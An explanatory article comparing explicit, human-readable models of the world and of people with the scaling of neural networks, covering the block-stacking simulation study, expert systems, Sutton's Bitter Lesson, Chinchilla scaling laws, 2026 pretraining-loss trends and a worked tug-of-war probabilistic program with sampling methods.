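# Explicit models of the world and of people as an alternative to scaling data and compute

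## What explicit models of the world and of people are

In artificial intelligence, an explicit model describes some part of the world using objects, variables and rules that a person can read and edit, and it can be run on its own. Examples are the street network in a route planner and the physics code of a video game. The AI systems that most people use have no such model at their core. They are built by training large neural networks, and for more than a decade the most reliable way to improve them has been scaling, which means using larger networks, more training data and more computation. A minority of researchers think part of the effort should go into systems that reason with explicit models of how the world works and of what people believe and want.

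### What a network learns and what scaling enlarges

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The weights, or parameters, start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The network learns parameter values, not rules that a person wrote or could read off by looking at the numbers.

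A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. To do this well across much of the internet, it has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how arguments run. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview from the AI news outlet Transformer, attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding to practice tasks whose answers software can check. A program checks each attempt, and training reinforces the behavior that led to correct answers.

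Scaling means increasing the number of parameters in a model, the amount of training data, and the computation used to train the model and to produce each answer. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. Computation at answering time became important later. A model tends to do better on hard questions when it writes out pages of intermediate steps before replying, though this takes more computation per question.

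### The parts of a world model

A world model is whatever a system uses to predict how a situation will unfold, including how its own actions will affect it. Its parts come from the theory of reinforcement learning, and *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's start-up World Labs, describes most of them. The *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including every object, position, velocity and property. The agent receives only *observations* of the state, such as the pixels of a camera image. It responds with *actions*, which change the state. The *rule of change* gives the next state from the present state and the action. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) writes this rule as a probability distribution over next states, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and uses a second distribution, p(oₜ | sₜ), to link the state to what the agent observes. Many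 definitions add a *reward*, a number that scores how well things are going.

Because the state stays hidden, an agent has to work with a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and revise it as observations come in. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory writes out the revision in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). In slightly simplified notation it is:

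bₜ(s) ∝ p(oₜ | s) · Σ p(s | s′, aₜ₋₁) · bₜ₋₁(s′)

The sum covers every possible previous state s′ and applies the rule of change to each. The first factor then raises the probability of states that fit the new observation and lowers the probability of the rest.

Some researchers mean only part of this by the term. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher judges it by whether it improves an agent's performance. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Agentic World Modeling* that results judged in these two ways are hard to compare. The definition in *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes systems that only generate plausible images or video. The broad sense is more useful for comparing rival approaches, as long as one says what form the model takes.

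### One table of blocks, three representations

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) showed people pictures of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table. Participants had to imagine the table being bumped hard enough to knock some blocks onto the floor, and judge whether more red or yellow blocks would fall. A machine could represent that scene in several ways.

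The researchers wrote an explicit model whose state lists each block's shape, position and mass, together with the table and any obstacles on its edges. Its rule of change is a physics engine, the kind of software that moves objects in video games, which applies gravity, friction and collisions over short time steps. The action is a bump, a force with a direction and a strength. A glance at a picture doesn't give exact positions, and the strength of the bump is unknown, so the program shifts the blocks by small random amounts, picks a bump, runs the engine and counts the blocks that land on the floor. It repeats this many times and averages the counts.

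Across 60 scenes, these averages correlated at 0.89 with people's judgments when the bump could come from any direction. The correlation fell to 0.68 when the researchers deleted the obstacles from the model, which suggests that people take the obstacles into account too. The test didn't show whether the program could extract a state from an image, because the researchers supplied the true layout of each scene, plus noise. It also measured agreement with ten people rather than physical accuracy.

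A latent model of the same table would use one network to turn the picture into an array of, say, several hundred numbers. A second network would take that array and a numerical code for the bump, and output the array for the next moment. A third would compute the answer from the final array. The position of the leftmost red block may well be encoded in the array, but it would be spread across many unlabeled numbers, and researchers would have to train another network to extract it.

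*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) counts such an array as a world model only if it holds more than the current observation, changes in a way that predicts what comes later, and reflects the consequences of the agent's actions, so compressing the picture is not enough. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, latent states take little compute to run forward over long stretches, but they can lose critical details and are harder to inspect.

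A video generator takes the picture as its first frame and draws the frames that follow. Any information it holds about the blocks is also latent, but it is trained to match how the frames look. World Labs calls such systems renderers, because they produce what a viewer would see, "not what is". *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference using pairs of almost identical starting images, some showing stacks of blocks or books, in which a tiny change decides what happens next. The best of 11 video models got both futures right in 18.3 per cent of pairs, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, mainly because the models kept drawing the same outcome for both images.

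A neural network with no readable state can do quite well at this task. On the pairs showing real-world scenes, the best video model scored 31.3 per cent, while a language model that also accepts images scored 87.3 per cent by answering in words. When the language model could write code to measure the image before answering, its score rose to 93.3 per cent. Explicit measurement helped more in close cases. In simulated scenes clustered around the tipping point, it raised accuracy on single images from 74.2 per cent to over 99.

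### Readable or not, built in or learned

Whether a model is explicit or latent depends on its form, which is easy to confuse with its origin, meaning whether people built it in or a machine learned it. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism*, contrast "explicit" world models, which people program by hand, with "implicit" ones, which networks learn. Their own system doesn't fit this contrast. Given an English description of, for example, a warehouse where robots restock the shelves, a language model plans the components and the messages that pass between them, then writes the code for each. The resulting simulator is code that any programmer can read, although no person wrote it.

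The word "explicit" is also ambiguous. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses it for any model that one can query directly for the next state, which can include a latent model. In the dispute over scaling, the relevant sense is that people can read the model's variables and rules.

With form and origin apart, four kinds of system fall into place:

| Kind of system | Form | Origin | What it would hold about the table |
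|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Explicit | Built in: engineers write down an expert's rules | "If a tall stack stands near the edge, it will fall" |
| Hand-written probabilistic model | Explicit | Mostly built in: scientists write the structure, and data settle the unknown values | Positions, masses and forces, with uncertainty, inside a physics engine |
| Program by a language model | Explicit | Mostly learned: a trained network writes the code from a description or from experience | Simulation code for this particular table |
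| Latent predictor | Latent | Learned from data | An array of numbers and a network that updates it |

The table has no row for models that are both latent and built in, because no engineer can set billions of parameters by hand. Animals may have such models. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT and the best-known advocate of explicit models of the mind, says in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that even a mouse's brain comes ready to build models of the physical world. He was also one of the three researchers behind the block experiment.

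Whether a model is written by people or learned is also a matter of degree. In a follow-up to the block study, Tenenbaum and his colleagues replaced the pictures with phrases such as "a tall stack of red blocks" and had a language model translate them into simulation code. The simulations predicted people's judgments almost as well as the picture-based model had. The language model wrote the code for the scenes, but Tenenbaum concedes that scientists wrote at least part of the world-modelling code in every domain where such models predict people well.

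### Models of people

A human model describes a person's beliefs, goals and decision rule. Beliefs are the probabilities the person assigns to possible states of the world. Goals are how much the person values each outcome and minds each drawback. The decision rule uses beliefs and goals to choose an action. The textbook rule picks the action a with the highest expected utility, Σ b(s) · U(s, a), where b(s) is the person's belief in state s and U(s, a) is the value of doing a in that state, minus the drawbacks. Human models, like other models, can be explicit or latent. A language model that guesses a customer's goal from an e-mail relies on a latent one.

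Suppose a woman with a tray is walking towards the table of blocks. If she thinks the blocks are glued down, she will squeeze past, but if she knows they are loose and wants the towers to stand, she will go round. The physics is the same in both cases, so to predict what she will do, a system needs to represent her beliefs about the blocks separately from their actual state. A camera can't record those beliefs. People also have models of one another, including guesses about what others believe, so what one person does next can depend on what she thinks someone else expects.

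Unlike falling blocks, people can change their behavior in response to a prediction. Someone who hears that she is about to bump the table, for example, takes care not to. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* is therefore cautious about social world models. It allows for models of small teams or narrowly defined institutions, though it calls even these speculative. It rejects the idea for whole nations, because a good record of past predictions guarantees little once people know about the model and respond to it.

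### From small-scale models to the turn to scale

In 1943, before AI research was a field, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, so that it can try out alternatives before it acts. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea into early AI, where the program SHRDLU answered questions about a simulated tabletop in the late 1960s, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. SHRDLU's hand-made model of the tabletop did not extend to realistic settings.

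Expert systems were the commercial attempt at explicit models. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their know-how into hundreds of if-then rules. One such system, XCON, configured computers to order for the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. The university page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* estimates that it was saving the company $25 million a year by then. But the rules needed expensive rewriting to keep them working.

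MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. The AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out that for a patient with cholera, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else (McCarthy, 1996, web edition). The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote that systems like MYCIN mostly used canned tactics instead of reasoning from first principles, and often did not record the limits of their knowledge.

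MYCIN's rules were explicit but contained hardly any model of the world. They linked a germ to a drug without representing a body that loses fluid by the hour. The collapse of expert systems is therefore stronger evidence against shallow rules than against explicit models of causes, although both are laborious to write by hand. Many people still took it as evidence against explicit models in general. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was asserting that "the world is its own best model".

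Explicit models came back into use through psychology. From the late 1990s, Tenenbaum and others built Bayesian models of cognition, which treat thinking as revising beliefs in response to evidence. From about 2015, these researchers could write such models as probabilistic programs, which are programs that include random choices. Over roughly the same period, neural networks became the dominant approach in AI. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and developers found that larger versions kept working better. This fitted the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more computation usually outperform methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

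Almost nobody now argues for scaling alone or explicit models alone. Tenenbaum calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing" and uses language models to write his programs. On the scaling side, the publication Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, sees a roughly even chance that human-level AI still needs one or two big ideas, and that OpenAI has hired a co-inventor of the transformer to look into new designs. Yann LeCun says that scaling language models will not reach human level. He favors JEPA, a different kind of learned network that predicts latent representations.

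The current dispute is over what to build into AI systems and where to spend money. Tenenbaum would build in a language for writing models and the machinery for reasoning over them. He thinks larger trials of this approach would take a tiny fraction of what is now spent on scaling. Investors have put more than $1 billion into LeCun's company, AMI Labs. The head of Odyssey, another world-model start-up, likens today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, which implies that much more scaling is still to come.

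## The case for scaling general learning methods

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the case for scaling. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods beat built-in knowledge. His argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Knowledge that researchers build into a system helps right away, but the gains level off, and the added machinery can make it harder for the system to use more computation. Search (trying out many possibilities) and learning both keep improving as computation grows. Building in knowledge looks sensible over the few years of a typical project, because the available computation hardly changes, but general methods do better over a couple of decades.

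Sutton advises building in only the methods by which a system can make discoveries, not the discoveries themselves. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and his examples include space, objects and multiple agents. Explicit models of the world and of people consist of such things, so if Sutton is right, writing them by hand is a dead end. His argument may not rule out a machine that writes its own explicit models, since that machine would also be searching and learning.

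Sutton's claim that the gains from built-in knowledge level off is a generalization from the history of four fields, which don't support it equally well.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second. Brute force had done better than researchers' attempts to capture how grandmasters understand the game. But Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge. Its engineers had designed thousands of features by hand for judging positions, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

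Go has too many possible moves for that kind of search, and programs full of hand-coded Go knowledge had stalled at the level of strong amateurs. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with neural networks that learned first from human games and then from self-play. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. This is the clearest evidence for Sutton's view, because removing human knowledge made the program stronger.

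Advocates of explicit models point out that programmers gave Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero the complete rules of chess and Go as code. A program can search ahead only if it can compute the result of each move. Both programs therefore had perfect explicit models of their games, and computation replaced only the human knowledge of how to play well. In 2019, DeepMind answered part of this objection with MuZero, which learned its own latent model for planning and matched the earlier programs at Go and chess. But MuZero still trained in a simulator that enforced the rules, and few problems outside games come with one.

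In the 1970s, the US defense research agency DARPA funded a speech recognition competition. As Sutton tells it, systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones that used hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has the parts of a world model except for actions. Its hidden state is the sound the speaker is making, and its observations are what the microphone picks up. Engineers chose the states, compiled pronunciation dictionaries and estimated the probabilities from data. The winning systems therefore used learned probabilities in place of hand-written rules, but their structure was still explicit. Neural networks replaced that structure only in the 2010s.

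Vision researchers spent decades designing detectors for edges, solid shapes and other features. In 2012, a network trained on more than a million labeled photographs named the objects in pictures far more accurately than systems built on those detectors. That result settled the debate in favor of learning for object recognition, but it is weaker evidence about models of how a scene will unfold, because a system can name a stack of blocks without being able to predict whether the stack will fall.

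### A formula for the returns to scale

Sutton did not quantify how much a given amount of computation improves performance. Researchers working on language models have since measured this using a quantity called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text, given the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Loss is also called log-perplexity.

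At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people don't write predictably. The second term is the penalty for having a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and then for ten times as much of both, they give:

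| Parameters | Training tokens | Floor (E) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so the second model needs a hundred times as much. This halves the gap between the model's loss and the floor, and raises the typical probability assigned to the correct next token from about 14 per cent to 16. Another hundredfold increase would reduce the loss by only about 0.06. Under this formula, returns to scale are dependable but diminishing.

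The formula was meant to show how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, had recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The smaller model did better on nearly every test.

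The formula's constants have held up less well than the idea behind it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their constants give losses of 1.97 and 1.89 for the two models in the table, and a higher floor, which leaves less to gain from scaling. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate beyond the computation used to fit it. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers now often train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run.

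### What a lower loss means for skill

Loss is an average over all tokens, most of them routine, and a decisive step in a proof counts no more than the word "the". A fall in the average can therefore hide very different changes in particular skills. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher overall on a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. It scored 12 points higher than Gopher in college physics and five points lower in college mathematics. Some of that is probably noise, since each test has only about a hundred questions, but nobody could have predicted either difference from the loss.

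Loss is also measured after pretraining, the text-prediction stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That later training can make a large difference to capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. For comparison, the top score on the research group Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks rose by about 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

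### The record in 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless treats loss as central in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. To support this, he published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not trained on.

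In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. These losses were measured on different text, so they can't be compared with the ones in the table. Under a standard scaling law, progress should slow unless developers add computation faster and faster or find better ways to use it. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time.

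The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Recent models train on more code, so a test on code could make them look better than they are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data for models whose weights are public, and found that the choice of text made little difference to how loss related to capability. This makes the bias towards code a less likely explanation, though there could still be a problem with OpenAI's particular sample.

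The approach has recently worked better than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were also too cautious, and only company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September. Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median predictions were close on most benchmarks, though 20 points too low on one for cybersecurity.

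The most striking results came in mathematics. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. An OpenAI model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In *gw's Shortform*, the online commentator gw (2026) guesses that this model was GPT-6.2 Astra or one that shared its pretraining, which would place it on the steep part of the loss curve. Nobody had to write a theory of how mathematicians think to get these results, and in that respect they are what Sutton would have predicted. They also come from a field in which a computer can check whether an argument is correct.

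### Where the human knowledge went

The earliest prominent reply to Sutton, Rodney Brooks's *A Better Lesson*, came within about a week. It argued that human ingenuity had moved within AI rather than disappeared from it. Brooks was not defending explicit models, since he had wanted robots to use the world as its own model. His main example was the convolutional network, the type behind the breakthrough in vision. Its designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and he thought that making a network learn this from scratch would multiply the computation by many orders of magnitude. He also described a network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in any light. Brooks said that fixing the problem with more training images would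 require people to collect and label them, which is another way of building in knowledge.

Later evidence has supported Sutton more on the first point. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a transformer with very little built-in knowledge about images did worse than convolutional networks when both were trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on hundreds of millions. The convolutional networks' built-in knowledge gave them an advantage only with the smaller dataset. Language models also learn from unlabeled text. People still choose the architecture, filter the data and design the training tasks, but each piece of this work now applies more widely. A network design can serve thousands of tasks, while an expert system's rule about tetracycline served one.

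Brooks also challenged Sutton's premise that computation will keep getting cheaper, noting that chip improvement had slowed. Since then, developers have kept computation growing largely by buying many more chips. Sutton's argument now depends on growing budgets as well as falling prices, and budgets can't grow exponentially forever.

Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent should learn to predict what will happen. He argued that they have no goal in the world and don't learn from the consequences of their actions. Training on human text might be one more way of putting human knowledge into a machine, and if so, he expects systems that learn from experience to eventually overtake language models.

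The new proofs partly answer Sutton's criticism. A model could not have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from existing text, because there wasn't one. A language model that attempts thousands of problems and learns from the ones it gets right is also learning from consequences, though only those that a checking program can detect. But Sutton wants agents that keep learning while they act in the world, and today's models mostly stop learning after training.

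Two months after that interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that AI was returning to an "age of research", only with bigger computers. He didn't think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he said that models generalize far worse than people do. Within about three months OpenAI's loss began its steep fall, so further gains from pretraining were clearly possible. Whether that refutes him depends on what caused the fall. Benchmarks of unfamiliar games, such as ARC-AGI-3, test his separate claim about generalization more directly than loss can.

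### Scale or new methods?

OpenAI's curve can't show how much of the recent progress came from scale, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would show whether newer models predict better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, rather than from larger pretraining runs.

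gw has an undramatic explanation for what happened next. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while research ideas and computing capacity piled up. The model it finished around March 2026 used both at once, and OpenAI's president described that model as two years of research coming to fruition. If this is right, the steep stretch is partly a backlog and may flatten out. It is also a case of research and scale working together, which is close to what Sutskever was describing.

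Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining. He fitted an equation to 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that predicts a model's capability score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best public models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (between 35 and 75 per cent, allowing for error) came from something other than better text prediction. The share may be different for the leading closed models. The estimate may also overstate the contribution of new methods, because developers of public models can train on the output of stronger closed models and so benefit indirectly from the scale of those models.

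The timing of recent speed-ups in AI capabilities is consistent with gains from large-scale reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once. Some people credit Anthropic's jump to AI agents that help with its research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

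The record of 2023 to 2026 supports Sutton's broader claim about search and learning, though it counts against the idea that a larger text predictor is enough. It does not show a return to hand-written knowledge, because reinforcement learning, which Sutton spent his career on, is a general learning method that takes a great deal of computation.

Learning by practice, however, depends on people having written down what counts as success. Software has tests, and mathematics has proof checkers, which are programs that contain the exact rules of valid inference. A model that practices against them is much like AlphaGo Zero, which found its own way of playing under rules that people had made explicit. No such program exists for caring for a patient or settling a dispute between neighbors, so a system has to get its feedback from slow and costly experience, from human judgments, or from a model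 of the situation that is good enough to practice in.

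## The case for explicit models and how they reason

Joshua Tenenbaum believes that intelligence begins with the ability to model the world. In his account, even animals without language can represent their surroundings, predict where an action will lead and choose accordingly. In people, language later extends these abilities. Developers of language models work in the opposite order. They start with a simple mechanism for learning patterns in text and hope that world models, reasoning and social understanding will emerge. Tenenbaum calls the two routes "growing up" and "scaling up".

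### Thought before language

Much of the case rests on how children develop, and *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence. Infants understand a good deal about objects and about other people's goals before they can talk. They then learn language from a tiny fraction of the number of words that a language model trains on. Deaf children with no access to a language invent one with the basic features of any other. Brain scans also show that the regions that process sentences are separate from those that handle other kinds of thinking.

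Tenenbaum adds that his colleagues at MIT could use GPT-2 to predict how the brain's language regions respond to a sentence, and how much longer people take to read one with a surprising twist. Such models do far worse on tasks that combine language with causal or social reasoning. He concludes that a thinking machine should use language models for language and other machinery for reasoning.

That machinery would use a world model to compare possible actions. It could predict the outcome of a familiar action from memories of what happened last time, but it would have to simulate the outcome of a new one using causal knowledge.

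Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman made an earlier version of this argument in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They described the everyday understanding of objects and other minds as "start-up software" that children already have when they begin to learn harder things, though they did not insist that it was innate. They also compared a DeepMind network that learned to play Atari games with a professional human player. The network had about 924 hours of practice on each game and the player had two, but on *Frostbite* the network still reached less than a tenth of the player's level.

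The comparison with children leaves out evolution, which shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. Training on the internet may therefore have to substitute for that history as well as for a childhood. If so, infants show that built-in structure is useful, but they are weak evidence about the most efficient way to give a machine that structure.

### Reasoning about a tug-of-war

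In this tradition, an explicit model usually takes the form of a probabilistic program, whose random choices stand for whatever the reasoner doesn't know. Cognitive scientists often use tug-of-war as an example, because the winner is easy to see and the causes of the win are hidden. Suppose that Sam and Val are each strong or weak with even odds. A strong person pulls with a force of 2 and a weak one with a force of 1. Each tries hard with probability 0.8, and otherwise the pull halves. A coin settles ties. As a program, in simplified notation, this is:

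```
strong(person) = coin(0.5)
tries(person)  = coin(0.8)
pull(person)   = (2 if strong, 1 if weak) × (1 if tries, 0.5 if not)
winner         = whoever pulls harder; if equal, coin(0.5)

observe: winner is Sam
ask:     strong(Sam)
```

Each run of the first four lines produces one imaginary match. The "observe" line restricts attention to the matches that Sam wins, and the "ask" line requests the share of those in which Sam is strong. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer:

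P(strong | wins) = P(wins | strong) × P(strong) / P(wins)

To apply it, one can list the four possibilities for Sam. Val pulls with a force of 2, 1 or 0.5, with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. If Sam pulls with a force of 2, Sam beats any weaker pull (0.6) and wins half of the ties (0.2), so Sam's probability of winning is 0.80. The same calculation gives the other entries in the third column.

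| Sam is | Probability beforehand | Chance of beating Val | Chance if Val is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and trying hard | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Strong and slacking | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Weak and trying hard | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Weak and slacking | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the second column by the third gives 0.32, 0.035, 0.14 and 0.005, which add up to a 0.50 chance that Sam wins. The two rows in which Sam is strong contribute 0.355 of that, so the probability that Sam is strong rises from 0.50 to 0.355/0.50, or 0.71.

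Then someone mentions that Val was ill and could only pull at half strength. The calculation now uses the last column instead of the third, and the probability that Sam is strong drops to 0.475/0.80, or 0.59. Statisticians call this explaining away. The illness accounts for part of the win, so the win is weaker evidence that Sam is strong.

The same program answers questions about everything else in the match. After the first result, the chance that Sam tried hard is 0.92 and the chance that Val is strong is 0.29. Learning of the illness raises the chance that Val is strong to 0.41, because losing while ill is not strong evidence of weakness. These updates all follow from the few lines that describe how a match works, whereas the engineers of an expert system would have to write a separate rule for each one.

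### What the explicit form is meant to gain

The first claimed advantage of such a system is that it needs less data. The tug-of-war program draws sensible conclusions from a single match. The block simulator of Battaglia and colleagues needed no practice at telling stable towers from unstable ones, because it could use its physics engine to predict which towers would fall. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a more demanding test, using a program that represented handwritten characters as sequences of pen strokes. The program was given one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find another among 20 candidates. It was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 13.5 per cent for a convolutional network. In all these cases, though, researchers had supplied knowledge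 that a network would have had to extract from data, such as the idea of a pen stroke in the character program.

A second advantage is that a program's parts can be recombined in situations nobody planned for. The tug-of-war program needs only one more line to handle teams, to add up the members' pulls. The block simulator could judge whether a tower would stand and, with no further training, which color of block would fall off a bumped table. It predicted people's answers to the second question almost as well as their answers to the first.

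Explicit models also quantify uncertainty. A language model may reply that Sam is "probably quite strong", whereas the program returns 0.71 and can show how it calculated the figure. But that figure reflects only the uncertainties included in the program. The program could not account for the illness until someone mentioned it, and any model that omits an important cause can give a precise but wrong answer.

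The last claim is that explicit models are easy to correct. If these athletes turn out to slack off half the time, changing 0.8 to 0.5 moves the answer for the original match from 0.71 to 0.69. A neural network has no single number that stands for effort. Telling a language model about the slacking in its prompt is even easier than editing code, but the model may not apply the correction consistently to every later answer.

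### When there are too many possibilities to list

The table for Sam has only four rows because the program makes so few random choices. A tournament with 12 athletes and six matches between teams of two involves 12 strengths and 24 efforts. Those 36 yes-or-no choices have about 69 billion possible combinations. If strength varies on a continuous scale, as it does in more realistic programs, the possibilities can't all be listed, so these programs estimate their answers by sampling.

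The simplest method, rejection sampling, runs the program many times, discards every run that contradicts the observations and counts the rest. Out of 1,000 simulated matches, Sam would win about 500 and would be strong in about 355 of those. The method wastes more runs as observations accumulate. Ten matches between ten different pairs of unknown athletes have 1,024 possible sets of winners, so only about one run in a thousand would agree with the observed results.

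Importance sampling keeps every run and gives it a weight. The program draws strengths and efforts at random, but it computes how likely the observed winner would then be instead of drawing a winner. Four runs in which both athletes try hard might look like this:

| Sam | Val | Weight: chance that Sam wins |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 1 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.5 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.5 |
| Weak | Strong | 0 |

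The weights add up to 2, and the runs in which Sam is strong account for 1.5 of that, so the estimate is 0.75. With more runs, including some in which people slack off, the estimate approaches 0.71.

The sampler can also favor explanations that look promising, provided the weights correct for the favoritism. The general formula for the weight is

w = p(x) · p(y | x) / q(x)

where x stands for the random choices, y for the observations, p for the model's probabilities and q for the probability with which the sampler picked x. If it picks a strong Sam 70 per cent of the time instead of 50, it multiplies the weights of those runs by 0.5/0.7 and the weights of the others by 0.5/0.3. A neural network can learn to make these guesses. Poor guesses make the estimate noisier, but with enough runs it still converges on the right answer, as long as the sampler never rules out a possible explanation.

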